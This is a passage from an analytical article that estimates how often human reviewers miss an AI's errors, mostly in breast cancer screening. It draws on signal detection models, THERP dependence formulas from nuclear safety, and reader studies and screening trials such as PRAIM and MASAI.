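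The same figures give a rough value for c. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and in 13% of all cases the AI was wrong but the person's first answer was right. So people's first answers were also wrong in about 10 of every 23 cases that the AI got wrong, which makes N about 43%. With a switching rate of 20%, c is 0.43 + 0.20 × 0.57, or about 55%.

Someone with only the overall averages would estimate c differently. People switched in about 29% of all disagreements, counting both correct and incorrect advice, and using that rate instead of 20% raises the estimate to 60%. Replacing only the 43% with people's error rate on all cases, about 31%, lowers it to 45%. Making both substitutions gives 51%, which is closer to the correct figure only because the two errors partly cancel out.

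Berger and colleagues use the adopt-or-decline formula in a model of how accurate people are with AI advice. For simplicity, they assume that people's first answers are equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. Their data suggest otherwise, since people's first answers were right on about 73% of the cases the AI got right and 57% of those it got wrong.

The way advice is displayed can also change its weight. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad. A weight measured with one display may therefore be wrong for another, even if the AI is the same.

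The weight may also depend on how confident the reader is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, suggests that confident people give more weight to their own initial assessment. Suppose the reader in the first table uses a weight of 0.5 when x is below 1 and 0.28 when it is above. Half the readings fall on each side of 1, so the average weight is still 0.39. But with a = −1, all the readings below 1 and none above it become misses, so c is 0.50 instead of 0.36. The average weight is not enough to calculate c, because c depends on the weight that readers use near the threshold.

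The value of w also depends on the scale used. The doctor who moved from 40% to 29.5% after seeing 5% had a w of 0.3 in percentage points. The same movement gives a w of 0.18 in log-odds, a scale on which statisticians often combine evidence. Many laboratory values of w come from guesses about dates, distances or people's weights, and people may not combine advice with their own estimates in the same way when judging the probability of disease.

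### Advice as a change of threshold

We can also describe the averaging reader as changing the standard of evidence. At w = 0.39 and a = −1, this reader misses exactly the cases that a reader relying only on private suspicion would miss if the threshold rose from 0 to 0.64. Researchers who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms have modelled operators this way since Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model in 1985. In this model, the operator demands less evidence after an alarm and more when there is no alarm.

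*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) works through an example in which a person and an aid are equally good at detecting a signal and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The person's best threshold is −0.693 without the aid, −1.321 after an alert and 0.313 after no alert, on a scale where signals have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The method in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* treats the signals that the aid detects separately from those it misses. It gives the person a miss rate of 12% without the aid (N) and 43% when the aid misses the signal (c).

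This person uses the aid as well as anyone could, yet misses 43% of the signals that the aid missed. Over all signals, the miss rate stays at about 12%, and false alarms fall from 58% to 45%. A c well above N therefore results from paying attention to an aid that is usually informative, and is not evidence of a bias. A reviewer could avoid it completely only by ignoring the aid or recognising its mistakes.

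People usually adjust their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, as operators did in the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review. In their example, someone who raised the threshold only half as far after silence would have a c of about 25%, but would also lose some of the benefit. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and found that people came close to using the aid as well as possible only when it was right 60% of the time and so deserved little weight. By contrast, students in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) kept responding to warnings that carried no information. A weight measured with a poor program may therefore be a bad estimate of the weight for a good one.

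The aid's own settings also affect c. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that the best alarm threshold for an automated monitor alone is not the best one for the monitor and its operator together. Suppose the designer in Meyer and Kuchar's example lowers the aid's threshold from −0.3 to −1, so that it misses 7% of signals instead of 21%. Silence is then stronger evidence that there is no signal, so the person's best threshold after silence rises to 0.84 and c rises from 43% to 63%. But the share of all signals that both of them miss falls from 9% to 4%, and the person's total misses fall slightly, from 12% to 11%. False alarms rise from 45% to 50%, which outweighs that gain in this example, where half the cases contain a signal and a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm. Because c can rise sharply while total misses fall slightly, an analyst comparing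 two programs also needs the total misses and false alarms for each.

These calculations assume that the person's information is unrelated to the aid's once we know whether a signal is present. Sorkin and Woods instead treat the two as partly correlated. If the same cases are hard for both, the correlation is positive, so the signals the aid misses would also look weaker to the person, and c would be higher than 43% at the same thresholds.

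Warnings and the absence of warnings may also need separate weights. Meyer suggests distinguishing compliance, which is acting when a warning appears, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when no warning appears. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), data tend to support the view that an aid's false alarms reduce compliance and its misses reduce reliance. An experiment with false-positive suggestions would then be weak evidence of how readers respond to false-negative ones.

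### Telling a moved threshold from a copied answer

A reader's threshold can appear to change even when their standard of evidence hasn't. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) points out that any tendency to agree with an aid will look like a change of threshold. For example, the adopt-or-decline reader in the first table never changes their threshold, but their misses rise from 16% to 49%, the same rise that a threshold shift of 0.97 standard deviations would produce.

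Healthy cases help to distinguish copying from a real change of threshold. If healthy cases have a mean suspicion of −1, the reader working alone raises a false alarm on 16% of them. If the reader adopts the AI's answer 39% of the time, false alarms on the healthy cases it correctly clears fall to 10%, which looks like a shift of just 0.30. A real change of threshold would produce the same shift in diseased and healthy cases, whereas copying makes the reader seem worse at telling them apart among the cases the AI has cleared.

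In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) compared these explanations in two experiments in which people judged numerical readings. A model in which people sometimes shift their threshold and sometimes defer to the aid fitted the data better than either explanation alone. The task was very different from radiology, but the result is a reason not to assume a group of readers follows one rule.

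### When AI changes the private reading

The model assumes that both kinds of invented reader would reach the same private judgment whether or not the AI was there. But people who expect help may search less carefully, as the eye-tracking work on CAD suggested. In the model, a less careful search lowers μ, just as a harder case would. A w measured after a careful first reading does not include this effect.

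The general threshold can move too. *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001) found that the mere existence of cues changed people's overall willingness to take risks. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in an online experiment judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time needed less evidence to say yes than those without AI. The difference was 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations, depending on the display, but overall accuracy was about the same.

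Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but their participants were members of the public, some of whom knew more about the task than others. The participants were also very reluctant to answer yes without AI. If the AI gave more yes answers than they did, some of them could have produced the lower threshold by copying its answers.

A shift of this size would still matter. In the first table's example with w = 0.39 and a = −1, lowering t by 0.34 cuts c from 0.36 to 0.18, and raising it by as much increases c to 0.58. The mammography experiments mostly pointed towards a stricter threshold, so an analyst who assumed a fixed threshold would probably predict too few missed cancers.

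### What a study needs to record

For a reliable conversion, researchers need four records for every reader and case: the reader's judgment before seeing the AI output, the output exactly as displayed, the final judgment on the same scale, and the decision that followed. They also need the true answer. With both a score and a decision, they can see where each reader's threshold lies and whether it moves. The individual values of w matter more than their mean, and researchers should report them separately for right and wrong advice, without replacing negative values with zero.

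Researchers have to use the reader's judgment before the AI output as an estimate of what the reader would have decided with no AI at all, but expecting help can change that judgment. Agarwal and colleagues used more than one design to address this. In one, radiologists read the same patients with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. In another, they gave an unaided assessment before seeing the AI's prediction. Comparing the two sets of unaided readings on the same cases would show whether knowing that advice is coming changes the first answer. The cases should include healthy patients, so that researchers can distinguish a general change of threshold from copying. They should also include enough real AI errors to measure N where the AI fails.

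Many experiments record much less. Among the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 studies used. Only about five measured accuracy separately for cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

Researchers who have all these records for their own cases can count how often readers err when the AI is wrong. They need the formulas only to predict c under other conditions, such as harder cases, more confident errors or a clinic with a lower threshold for biopsy. They can test the formulas by fitting the model to some of the AI's errors, predicting c for errors with different displayed scores, and comparing the predictions with the counts.

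## How often would a human reviewer miss an error the AI has made?

Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar question since the 1970s. To assess a power plant's safety, they need to know how often one person will make a mistake and a second person assigned to check the work will miss it. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, draft 1980, final version 1983) gave formulas for this as part of a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Analysts still use the formulas unchanged, according to *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026).

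If two people each err 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will err about once in 10,000 attempts. Swain and Guttmann considered such independence between a worker and a checker very unusual, so they defined five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second person errs after the first has erred. When a person reviews an AI's output, the formula gives the conditional error probability, c, from the reviewer's unaided error rate, N.

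| Level of dependence | Formula for c | d | c if N is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 | 20% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.05 | 24% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.14 | 31% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All five formulas are versions of c = N + d(1 − N), where d is the dependence coefficient. For low dependence, d is 1/20, which gives c = (1 + 19N)/20. THERP therefore assumes that the earlier mistake causes a fixed share, d, of otherwise successful checks to fail.

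Swain and Guttmann chose the values of d by judgment. They first considered a logarithmic scale, but its joint error rates seemed unrealistically low, such as 0.00004 for two tasks with low dependence and error rates of 0.003 each. They also tried placing the three middle levels a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way from N to 1. With an N of 1%, the lowest of these would raise c to about 26%, which seemed too large a jump for "low" dependence. They settled on roughly 5%, 15% and 50% because these gave believable results for nuclear plants, and advised analysts to use real data wherever they had any.

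### Estimating d from counts

Yang and Park show how to estimate the degree of dependence from an experiment. If the first action fails in w trials, both actions fail in m of them, and the second action has a basic error rate of k, their formula is

d = (m − wk)/(w(1 − k)).

Dividing the top and bottom by w gives (m/w − k)/(1 − k). Since m/w is c and k is N, this equals (c − N)/(1 − N).

Yang and Park estimated d from students operating a simulated nuclear plant and got values from 0.20 to 1.00 for eight pairs of actions. Each value rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of N. In one pair, when the first action failed, the second failed 53% of the time. They used a general-purpose error rate of 0.1% for N, which gives a d of 0.53. But about a third of the students failed that second action overall, and an N of one-third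 gives a d of 0.30.

Mistakes earlier in the procedure may already have raised the observed rate, which was a reason not to use it. The best value of d is therefore probably between 0.30 and 0.53.

THERP's levels of dependence also have to account for difficulties that affect both the original work and the check. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a man checking his own tax return. Dependence is high if he adds a column of figures the same way twice, and low if he adds it in the opposite direction the second time. If he checks the return the next day, he will have forgotten the sums, so his arithmetic will be nearly independent. But he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again, because the form causes that error.

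In reader studies, researchers can remove shared difficulty from d by measuring N on the cases the AI got wrong. In Alberdi and colleagues' follow-up experiment, c was 61% and N on the same cancers was 43%, which gives a d of 0.32. Using the unaided miss rate for all the cancers in the set, 32%, would give a d of 0.43. Each N gives 61% when combined with its own d, but combining the 32% with the d of 0.32 would give only 54%.

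According to Swain and Guttmann's guidance for analysts without data, dependence rises when two actions are close together in time and space, serve the same function, or are performed by people with similar training and status. An analyst in doubt should choose the higher level. An AI's mark usually appears on the image that the reader is judging, often at the same moment, which suggests high dependence and a d of 0.5.

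### Values from experiments with an unaided reading

The table covers experiments in which people read the cases the AI got wrong both with and without its output. None of the publications gives d, so the values below are calculated from their published results. The same readers worked under both conditions in every experiment except Alberdi and colleagues' follow-up, where different readers provided the unaided results.

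| Study and readers | The AI's error | N | c | d | Rough 95% range for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancer | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Alberdi and colleagues, follow-up | Missed cancer, all | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| The same, no marks | Missed cancer | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| The same, marks only in wrong places | Missed cancer | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
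| Earlier British trial of the same program | Missed cancer | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.05 | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Taib and colleagues | False alarm | 0.79 | 0.61 | −0.86 | −2.0 to −0.3 |
| Alberdi and colleagues, follow-up | False alarm | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.06 | Includes 0 |
| Earlier British trial of the same program | False alarm | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Includes 0 |
| Kim and colleagues, residents | False alarm | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
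| Kim and colleagues, neuroradiologists | False alarm | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.11 | Includes 0 |

The ranges are approximate. Those for Taib and colleagues are calculated as if all ten readers changed their minds about the same cases, so the evidence amounts to one reader's decisions. If they changed their minds about different cases, the true ranges are narrower. The ranges for Alberdi and colleagues' missed cancers are based on the published test statistics and leave out the uncertainty from using only 20 cancers. The range for the residents treats 30 judgments by three people as independent, so it is too narrow.

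For missed cancers, d ranges from 0.05 to 0.54. The lowest value comes from the British trial, which has the strongest design. The fixed order of the rounds may have raised the estimate from Taib and colleagues, and differences between the two groups of readers may have raised the estimate from Alberdi and colleagues. Leaving out the six cancers that were probably invisible also lowers Alberdi and colleagues' overall d from 0.32 to 0.24.

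But the trial tested an older program that only marked places on the image, and a modern program that gives scores may have more influence. The experiments on skin lesions and dermatology questions, which recorded an answer before showing advice, gave d values of 0.14 and 0.35. A d from about 0 to 0.5 is therefore plausible for experienced readers when the AI misses something. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

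The trial also shows why d has to be a net figure. On the cancers that the program missed, readers changed 89 of roughly 320 correct decisions to wrong ones, a loss of about 28% by a measure like the over-reliance count in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. They also changed 73 wrong decisions to right ones, so the net loss was only 5%.

### Values that are probably too high

Several well-known experiments did not test readers without AI, so the only available substitute for N is the readers' error rate when the AI's suggestion was right. That rate is usually lower than the true N, which makes d too high. The table gives the resulting values, with ranges that reflect only the variation between readers.

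| Study and readers | Errors when the suggestion was right | c | d, probably too high | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.51 |
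| Gaube and colleagues, other physicians | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, boxes | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, example images | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.76 |

The narrow ranges can be misleading because they leave out the probably larger uncertainty about N. Suppose Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists would have graded 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, instead of the 82% they achieved with correct suggestions. Their d would then be 0.30, not 0.45. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 50% correctly on their own, their d would be 0.60 instead of 0.75. Such corrections probably wouldn't change the ranking by experience, but they could change the values a lot.

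The c column doesn't have this problem, because it comes directly from people's answers to wrong suggestions. An analyst whose reviewers and cases closely resembled those in one of these experiments could use that experiment's c without knowing N or d. The analyst needs d only to apply the result to reviewers with a different unaided error rate.

Tschandl and Rinner's experiment with switched diagnoses is not in the table because its d of roughly 0.1 rests on an assumed N.

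### Why one value cannot cover both kinds of error

For false alarms, Taib and colleagues' results give a d of −0.86. A negative d means that readers made fewer errors when the program was wrong than when they worked alone. It is not a share, and it can fall below −1 when readers start with few correct answers. These readers had cleared only 21% of the healthy women without AI, so a gain of 18 percentage points produces a large negative d. The same gain removed about 23% of their original errors, which is easier to interpret.

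Applying the d of 0.45 from the missed cancers to these false alarms would give a predicted c of 0.79 + 0.45 × 0.21, or 88%, but the readers' actual error rate was 61%.

THERP would not have predicted this improvement either, because Swain and Guttmann considered only positive dependence. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, compare THERP with the full range of dependence in probability theory, where one error can also make a later success more likely. Yang and Park replace any negative estimate with zero. This is cautious in a safety assessment, because it never assumes that a wrong suggestion makes people more accurate. But it also biases an average of many estimates upwards, because it raises chance results that fall below zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

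For false alarms, d is sometimes positive. In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment, residents recommended unnecessary follow-up for 10 of 30 false alarms when reading without AI and for 22 of 30 when the program had marked them, so d was 0.60. The numbers were 11 and 12 for board-certified radiologists, and 11 and 9 for neuroradiologists, whose difference could easily be due to chance.

People may also accept some false alarms much more often than others. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed another reader's marks on mammograms and could accept or dismiss them or add their own. When the marks came from an AI, the radiologists failed to correct 37% of its false alarms on large harmless calcium deposits, 54% of those on tiny ones and 79% of those on harmless masses. These rates don't isolate the AI's influence,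 because a harmless mass may also look suspicious to a radiologist working alone.

An AI's miss rate can also differ greatly from its false alarm rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google program on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. The program detected 54.1% of the cancers and cleared 94.3% of the healthy women. The published detection rates imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, so for every 1,000 women screened, the program would miss about 8 cancers and raise about 56 false alarms.

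So only about one in eight of the program's errors would be a missed cancer. If reviewers corrected most of the false alarms and none of the misses, their overall rate of catching errors could still look excellent. An analyst needs separate values of N, c and the AI's error rate for misses and for false alarms.

### How many of the AI's errors get through

Consider a system in which an AI makes yes-or-no decisions and a person reviews each one. The AI errs on 5% of cases, and the person working alone would err on 20% of cases, whether or not the AI got them right. If the AI's output had no influence, both would err on 5% × 20%, or 1%, of cases. With a d of 0.45,

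c = 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.56,

and 5% × 56%, or 2.8%, of all cases would contain an AI error that the reviewer missed. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate this by almost two-thirds.

The figure would be higher still if the cases the AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people. If a person working alone still errs on 20% of all cases but on 43% of those the AI gets wrong, as unaided readers did in Alberdi and colleagues' follow-up, both would err on 2.2% of all cases even without any influence from the AI. With the follow-up's d of 0.32, this rises to 3.1%. Slightly more than half of the 2.1-point increase over the simple estimate of 1% comes from hard cases, and changing how the AI's output appears on the screen would not remove that part.

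More skilled reviewers would reduce undetected errors only slightly if d stays at 0.45. Halving N from 20% to 10% lowers c only from 56% to about 51%, and undetected errors from 2.8% to 2.5%, whereas under independence it would halve them. When d is large, most of the errors that get through are ones the reviewer could have caught alone, so reducing d helps more than reducing N. Keeping N at 20% and halving d to 0.225 lowers undetected errors to 1.9%.

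A second reviewer may also add less protection than expected, because the same AI output influences both reviewers and both find the same cases hard. If each reviewer misses 56% of the AI's errors and their misses are unrelated, both would miss 31% of the errors, leaving an undetected error in 1.6% of all cases. If their misses instead have THERP's high level of dependence, both would miss about 44%, leaving an undetected error in 2.2% of cases.

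Alberdi and colleagues' follow-up suggests that reviewers can miss the same cancers. At least 18 of the 20 readers with CAD missed the same seven of the nine unmarked cancers, and all 20 missed two of them. In the group without CAD, six of 19 readers recalled one of those two women and four recalled the other, although both cancers were probably invisible. For cancers like these, a hospital would gain little by having more people look at the same image. For visible ones, a second reviewer who doesn't see the AI's output would at least not be influenced by it.

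### When total error still falls

The total number of errors also depends on the 95% of cases the AI gets right. Suppose correct output lowers the reviewer's error rate on those cases from 20% to 5%. The table compares three ways of making the decisions, with figures given as percentages of all cases.

| Who decides | Errors where the AI is wrong | Errors where the AI is right | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
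| Person alone | 1.0% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Person reviewing AI output | 2.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| AI alone | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

The person makes far fewer errors with the AI than without it, although errors on the cases the AI gets wrong almost triple. A much smaller benefit would still reduce total errors, as long as the person's error rate on the cases the AI gets right fell below about 18%. Kim and colleagues observed such a trade-off in an experiment. False alarms misled the residents, but sensitivity across all nine readers rose from 88% to 97% with the program, and specificity stayed at 79%.

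But the AI alone makes the fewest errors in the table, at 5% of cases. The reviewer corrects its mistakes in 2.2% of all cases but wrongly overrules it in 4.8%. Review would reduce total errors only if the reviewer erred on fewer than about 2.3% of the cases that the AI gets right. A person who checks an accurate system can therefore make the results less accurate on average by intervening too often.

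*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives counts for both kinds of intervention. The initial marks came from the AI in about half of its 1,760 readings and from another radiologist in the rest. The published counts combine both groups of readings.

| Initial reading | Number | Reviewer's final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 32 (62%) |
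| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 201 (51%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The initial readers made 446 errors. The reviewers corrected 213 of them and introduced 68 new ones, leaving 301. Review was worthwhile there, but the initial readers had erred on 25% of the readings. If they had erred on only 5% and the reviewers had behaved the same way, the reviewers would have corrected errors on 2.4% of readings and introduced errors on 4.9%. For reviewers who behave this way, review reduces the total number of errors only if the initial readers err on more than about 10% of readings. Reviewers might intervene less often if they knew the system was more accurate, which would lower that threshold.

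Nearly all of the benefit came from removing false alarms. The reviewers found 20 cancers that the initial reader had missed, but they dismissed 13 that it had found, a net gain of seven out of 368. The AI was the initial reader in all 13 cases. The reviewers therefore gave much less protection against missed cancers than the overall correction rate of 48% suggests.

The reviewers never read the images unaided, so these counts can't show how much the initial marks influenced them. The study's statistical model suggests that they corrected the AI's errors more readily than another radiologist's, and that the difference was mainly in false alarms. The combined 51% therefore probably overstates how often they failed to correct the AI's false alarms.

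An average also gives every error equal weight. If wrongly overruling the AI causes only a short delay, while one of its undetected errors could kill someone, review can be worthwhile even if it raises the total number of errors. In the invented system, the reviewer prevents 2.2 of the AI's errors per 100 cases and introduces about 4.8 others. Review is worthwhile if the errors it prevents are, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as those it introduces. Under independence, the reviewer would have prevented 4 errors per 100 cases, and a ratio of about 1.2 would have been enough.

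## Do the laboratory figures hold in working practice?

Readers in experiments on wrong suggestions see far more AI errors than they would at work. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in Taib and colleagues' experiment, 47% were. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women. Its AI program tagged 57% of their mammograms as normal. Radiologists read 107,164 of the tagged mammograms without AI support and found 25 cancers, or one in about 4,300. At that rate, a radiologist reading 5,000 mammograms a year would find a cancer in one tagged as normal less than once a year.

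The conditional error probability, c, could therefore be quite different at work, and the rarity of errors is only one of the reasons.

### Why c could be higher in the clinic

Frequent errors can make readers wary, as may have happened with the radiographers who lost trust in a poor program. A reader who sees one error a year has much less reason to expect another. Warnings may not make up for this, since the strong warning in the Warwick experiments made no clear difference to missed cancers when cancers were rarer.

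Trust may also grow with use. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. An early analysis found 20% more cancers with AI, and the full analysis found 29% more. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the program as they learned what happened to the women they recalled. The rise from 20% to 29% could also be due to chance.

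If they are right, the radiologists got uneven feedback. A radiologist soon hears that a woman the AI flagged has cancer, but a cancer that both of them missed may go undetected for two years. Radiologists would then learn more from experience about the program's successes than about its failures.

Conti lists fatigue, haste, distractions and interruptions among the causes of missed findings, and all four are usually less common in experiments than in working practice. They would raise the unaided error rate, N, and c would rise with it even if suggestions had no more influence than before. If N rose from 12% to 30%, as it did between laboratory and clinic for Evans and colleagues' radiologists, c would rise from 52% to 62% with a dependence coefficient, d, of 0.45.

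Over time, people who work with AI may lose some of their own skill. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working unaided found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. But an experiment that lasts a few sessions couldn't detect such a decline.

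### Why c could be lower in the clinic

Doctors responsible for real patients may check more carefully than volunteers in an experiment, but there is little evidence that they do. Evans and colleagues' radiologists did worse in the clinic, so any extra care did not outweigh the other differences. Fear of legal trouble may even raise c for false alarms, as two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment suggested.

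There is better evidence that information from outside the image helps. Radiologists in MASAI's AI group recalled 1,110 women, 169 of them because of symptoms the women had reported. If a program that scores only the mammogram misses the cancer in such a case, the radiologist still has a reason to recall the woman. Readers in experiments often have no such information.

Colleagues can also catch errors, at least false alarms. In PRAIM, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. The program had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

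If none of the rejected alerts concerned a real cancer, 2,029 alerts were false alarms. Radiologists accepted 873 of those (43%), but only 337 (17%) led to a recall. The 43% may exaggerate how often a false alarm convinced a radiologist, because accepting an alert only sent the case for discussion. Still, a c measured on individual readers would have been far too high for the final decision. Discussion does not protect against a miss that neither reader questions, because the case never reaches the group.

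### Are real errors harder to catch than planted ones?

The cancers that AI misses in practice are often hard to see. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Reveals Key Traits of Breast Cancers Often Missed by AI Tools* reports that Lunit's program missed 154 of 1,097 cancers (14%), and that the missed cancers were more likely than the others to be 2 cm or smaller. An experimenter who shows readers a falsely reassuring AI score for an obvious cancer may therefore underestimate c.

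Some cancers are not visible on the screening mammogram. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening. The AI had given 41% of them a low score, and radiologists judged that 63% of those low-scoring cancers had not been visible at screening. For such a cancer, N is close to 100% whatever the screen displays, so the AI's output does almost no harm and human review gives almost no protection.

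Test sets can easily leave these cancers out. If researchers collect only cancers that radiologists found at screening, then a radiologist once caught every cancer in the set that the AI misses, so both N and c are too low. The omission could be large. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian analysis, 93% of the cancers found at screening were among the 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores, compared with 38% of interval cancers.

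Humans and AI also miss the same cancers in ordinary practice. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined patients with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI marked the right place in only three of the 18 cancers that screening had missed. This overlap can't show whether the AI influenced anyone. None of these analyses compares decisions on the same AI misses with and without the AI output, so they describe the errors that reviewers face but leave c unknown.

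### What the screening studies have observed

Screening studies have mostly found that AI helps on average. The table includes a July 2026 study of 60 general radiologists, reported in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026). The PRAIM figures are adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Study | Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Recalled, without AI | Recalled, with AI |
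|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| PRAIM | 5.7 | 6.7 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| July 2026, general radiologists | 3.8 | 5.0 | 9.1% | 10.4% |

MASAI's final results also cover cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is strong evidence that AI-supported screening as a whole worked at least as well as standard screening, with 44% fewer readings.

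The trial gives little information about c. There were about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, including those found after screening. If the program missed a tenth of them, or 0.8 per 1,000, and its output raised c on those from 50% to 80%, readers would miss about 0.24 more cancers per 1,000 women. The trial's 95% interval for the difference in interval cancers runs from roughly 0.6 fewer to 0.3 more per 1,000, so it does not rule out harm of this size. The extra cancers found with the AI's help would also hide such harm.

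Sánchez concludes that randomised trials support the benefits of AI in detection tasks, while the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or weaker designs. This imbalance is partly due to what the trials measure, since totals can hide a high c.

MASAI recorded how radiologists responded to the AI's strongest warnings. The program marked about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the women, so they clearly did not follow the program blindly. False alarms were also almost equally common with AI (772) and without it (765). However, this evidence concerns the highest scores, and the danger of missing a cancer arises when the AI gives a low score.

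By design, radiologists saw the score before they read the mammogram. Hernström and colleagues describe the aim as a "beneficial bias", with low scores making radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and high scores making them less likely to miss a cancer. If this worked as intended, it would also have made them more likely to miss a cancer when the score was low.

An analysis that could test this was under way in early 2026. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto that the team was running the same program on the control group's mammograms. The team can then compare decisions on low-scoring examinations with and without AI. However, one radiologist read each low-scoring examination in the AI group, while two did so in the control group. If the AI group missed more of the low-scoring cancers, the cause could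 be the lack of a second reader rather than the score. The comparison will be cleaner for high-scoring examinations, which two radiologists read in both groups.

### An estimate of d from PRAIM

PRAIM comes closest to measuring how readers perform on real AI misses, because the AI program scored every mammogram, including those that radiologists read without its support. Among mammograms that the program tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with AI support (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 without it (2.3 per 10,000).

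These counts are enough for a rough estimate of d, even though nobody knows how many cancers both human and AI missed. Rearranging the definition of d gives

1 − d = (1 − c)/(1 − N).

The right-hand side is the share of AI-missed cancers that readers find with the output, divided by the share they find without it. If those cancers were equally common in the two groups, this equals the ratio of the detection rates, which is 0.55. That makes d about 0.45, with a rough 95% range from 0 to 0.7. Taib and colleagues' experiment also gave 0.45, but with only 45 cancers the close match is partly luck.

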